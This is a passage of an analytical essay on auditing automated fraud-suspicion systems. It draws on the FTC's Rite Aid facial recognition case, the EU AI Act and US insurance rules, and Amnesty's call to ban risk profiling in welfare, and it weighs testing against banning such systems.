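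Outsiders can sometimes test a secret system by sending it made-up cases. Researchers who study hiring send employers pairs of fictional CVs that differ only in the name. Testing an insurer this way would mean submitting false claims, which is fraud, and testing a payment firm would mean using stolen or invented cards. An auditor could ask real customers to share their records, as Kashmir Hill did with Sift, but volunteers are not a random sample, and their files rarely show who was flagged and then cleared. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. Researchers could use it to study Meta's account bans, but it doesn't cover insurers.

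Unlike researchers, regulators can demand information from companies. In December 2023 the FTC settled a case against the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. The software compared shoppers with photographs of people the company suspected of theft or other misconduct. Staff followed or searched some of the people it matched, or told them to leave, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had used poor-quality photographs and had not tracked how often the matches were wrong. In one five-day period a single photograph set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops across the country, and one person is very unlikely to have caused them all. False matches were more common in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

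These are the FTC's allegations, and Rite Aid settled without admitting them. It said the technology had been a pilot in a limited number of shops and that it had stopped using it more than three years earlier. The order barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any models built on them. Before using a similar automated system, it would have to test it, tell customers about it and investigate their complaints. Anyone who counted alerts per photograph would have noticed the 900 alerts, so the check in the audit table that takes the least work would have exposed the fault within a week. The case concerned one company and one kind of software, but there is no obvious reason to expect a firm that never counts its false matches to count its false fraud flags.

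### What the law asks of operators

Organisations that run AI systems to judge customers' trustworthiness have legal duties even if nobody complains. The strictest are in the EU's AI Act.

Since February 2025 the Act has banned two practices that come close to suspicion scoring. The first is social scoring, which means evaluating people over time from their social behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly, either in a context unrelated to where the data came from or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did. The ban covers companies as well as governments. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give the example of a welfare agency that estimates the probability of fraud from facts with no apparent connection to it, such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media. A company that scored guests on the factors described in Trooly's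 patent would be at risk under this rule, but an insurer that scores a claim on the photographs sent with it would not.

The second ban covers predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or an assessment of personality traits. Software remains lawful if it supports a human assessment and objective, verifiable facts already link the person to a crime. According to the Act's preamble, the ban also does not cover tools that use suspicious transactions to look for financial fraud by companies. The word "solely" leaves much the same gap here as in the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, because an agency can add one fact about a claimant's conduct to a profile of her circumstances and argue that it no longer relies on the profile alone.

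Besides its bans, the Act lists high-risk uses, whose operators have to manage risks, keep logs, use suitable data and arrange human oversight. The list includes software that public authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. It also includes credit scoring software, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. In insurance, it covers only pricing and risk assessment for life and health cover. The high-risk duties therefore don't apply to a bank's fraud detector and, from the wording of the list, don't appear to apply to a motor insurer's claims model, but they probably do apply to a benefit agency's model. An agency might argue that a model which only selects cases for checking does not assess entitlement. This is harder to argue because the Act's usual exemption for minor tools does not apply to any listed system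 that profiles people.

The Act therefore places the most duties on the systems that outsiders already know most about. The exception for fraud detection has a reasonable motive, since banks have to stop fraud within seconds and customers want them to. But it depends on the software's purpose rather than its effect on people, so a fraud score that leads a bank to close someone's only account is exempt from duties that apply to a credit score for a small loan.

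The Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. This would help with the problem that stopped the British department. Britain is outside the EU, but a Dutch or Swedish agency could use the provision.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for listed uses like these. The original text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Operators should check which dates are in force.

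American insurance law comes closer to the driver's case. A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms built on it, in ways that discriminate unfairly by race, sex, disability and similar characteristics. It applies to claims management as well as pricing. The state's detailed rules on governance and testing first covered life insurers, in 2023, and now also cover private car and health insurers. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin that about half the states have since issued in some form. Under the bulletin, which mentions fraud detection, insurers should have a written programme for their use of AI and be ready to show regulators their tests for errors and bias.

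Under these documents, insurers are expected to test their systems but need not publish the results, so a regulator might learn the false positive rate of the driver's insurer while the driver does not. Informing only the regulator may be enough if regulators ask for random control samples, which the bulletin does not require. Without those samples, an insurer can report its precision, and perhaps its flags by neighbourhood, and leave out how many honest people it flagged.

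### Repair or ban

In June 2026 Amnesty International argued that no amount of testing can make such systems acceptable in public benefits. Its report *Automating Suspicion* reviews 133 academic publications and calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, policing and migration, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Amnesty defines risk profiling as estimating how likely people are to break a rule and selecting them mainly by statistical probabilities rather than by conduct that concretely points to fraud. The ban would cover formulas that people wrote, like the one for Dutch students, as well as models that learn. It would not cover insurers and shops, though Amnesty wants due diligence, transparency and means of redress there.

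Amnesty argues that a profile will single out groups that have already suffered discrimination, because data about people reflect past inequality. It says removing ethnicity or postcode won't help, because other data carry the same information. Human rights law allows such unequal treatment only with a reasonable and objective justification. Amnesty says governments have no such justification, because they have not shown that the profiles reduce fraud and the harm outweighs whatever the profiles do achieve.

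The British and Dutch tests support the first step, and Amsterdam's also supports Amnesty's doubts about technical fixes. The third step is the debatable one, and much of it depends on labels. Amnesty says that fraud can't be measured reliably, so agencies use substitutes such as honest mistakes. It argues that models trained on these substitutes lack a sound "ground truth", meaning known right answers to test predictions against.

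It therefore also considers it a mistake to use random samples as ground truth for building profiles. As the Swedish two-day rule showed, a random sample removes the bias in who gets checked but not in how the agency labels what it finds.

The objection is much stronger against predicting fraud than against predicting wrong payments. A parent's employer knows whether she was at work on a day she claimed for. A random sample of claims with answers this reliable shows how often claims are wrong and which wrong claims a model misses. An agency that aimed only to find and correct wrong payments would answer this part of Amnesty's case, but it would still have to explain why it checks some groups more than others.

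Amnesty also rejects the usual defence that a model finds more than random selection, which it calls a "shallow and unreliable measure" of effectiveness. It wants evidence that the system reduces offending. Schofield's letter is awkward for the department here, because the model performs almost three times as well as random selection but has still saved less than £5.0 million. The comparison does matter to the legal question, though, because random selection is the obvious way to check people without treating groups differently. It shows how much that equal treatment would cost. For the British advances model, the cost is up to about £1.1 million a year, a small sum for a government.

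Switching to random checks would increase the number of honest people investigated by more in Sweden, because the profile found errors almost twice as often as random selection did. With the same number of checks, an agency choosing people at random would find about half as many errors, and about 66 of every 100 people it checked would have done nothing wrong, up from 36. Those 66 would be a fair cross-section of parents, with no group checked more often because of its statistics. Someone who thinks the main wrong is singling people out will accept that increase, while someone who counts the total number of honest people disturbed may not. These results also make it hard to accept Amnesty's stronger claim that such systems fail on their own terms. Both systems rank cases better than chance, though most of the people they flag may still be honest, since the Swedish figure concerns errors and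 not fraud.

The best argument for keeping tested systems is that whatever replaces them may be harder to examine. Without profiles, an agency may go back to caseworkers' judgement, as Amsterdam did, and that judgement has no published weights and leaves no scores to audit. If Britain banned its model and left staff to pick out requests that looked odd, nobody could tabulate the people they flagged by age and nationality. A ban would do most good if the law also specified how agencies may choose whom to check, for instance at random or on evidence from the case itself, such as an employer's record that contradicts the claim.

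The case for testing, however, depends on bad results having consequences. Amnesty worries that technical safeguards hinder bans, and the record is mixed. Amsterdam set targets for its model in advance and dropped it when it missed them. Britain's department found that its model flagged some groups far too often, but decided it was "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using it while planning to retrain it. The Swedish agency's test would have passed a model that selected nearly four times as many women as men.

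An operator can deal with this by writing down before the test what result would make it switch the system off, and by giving the decision to someone who does not run the system. The British department already had a suitable threshold: it calls a disparity notable if one group's rate is more than 1.25 times another's. The model exceeded that threshold for non-UK nationals and for every age group except those aged 25 to 34. If the department had been required to stop using the model at that point, it would have had to choose its reviews at random until the retrained model passed. By its own savings figures, this would have cost it less than £100,000 a month.
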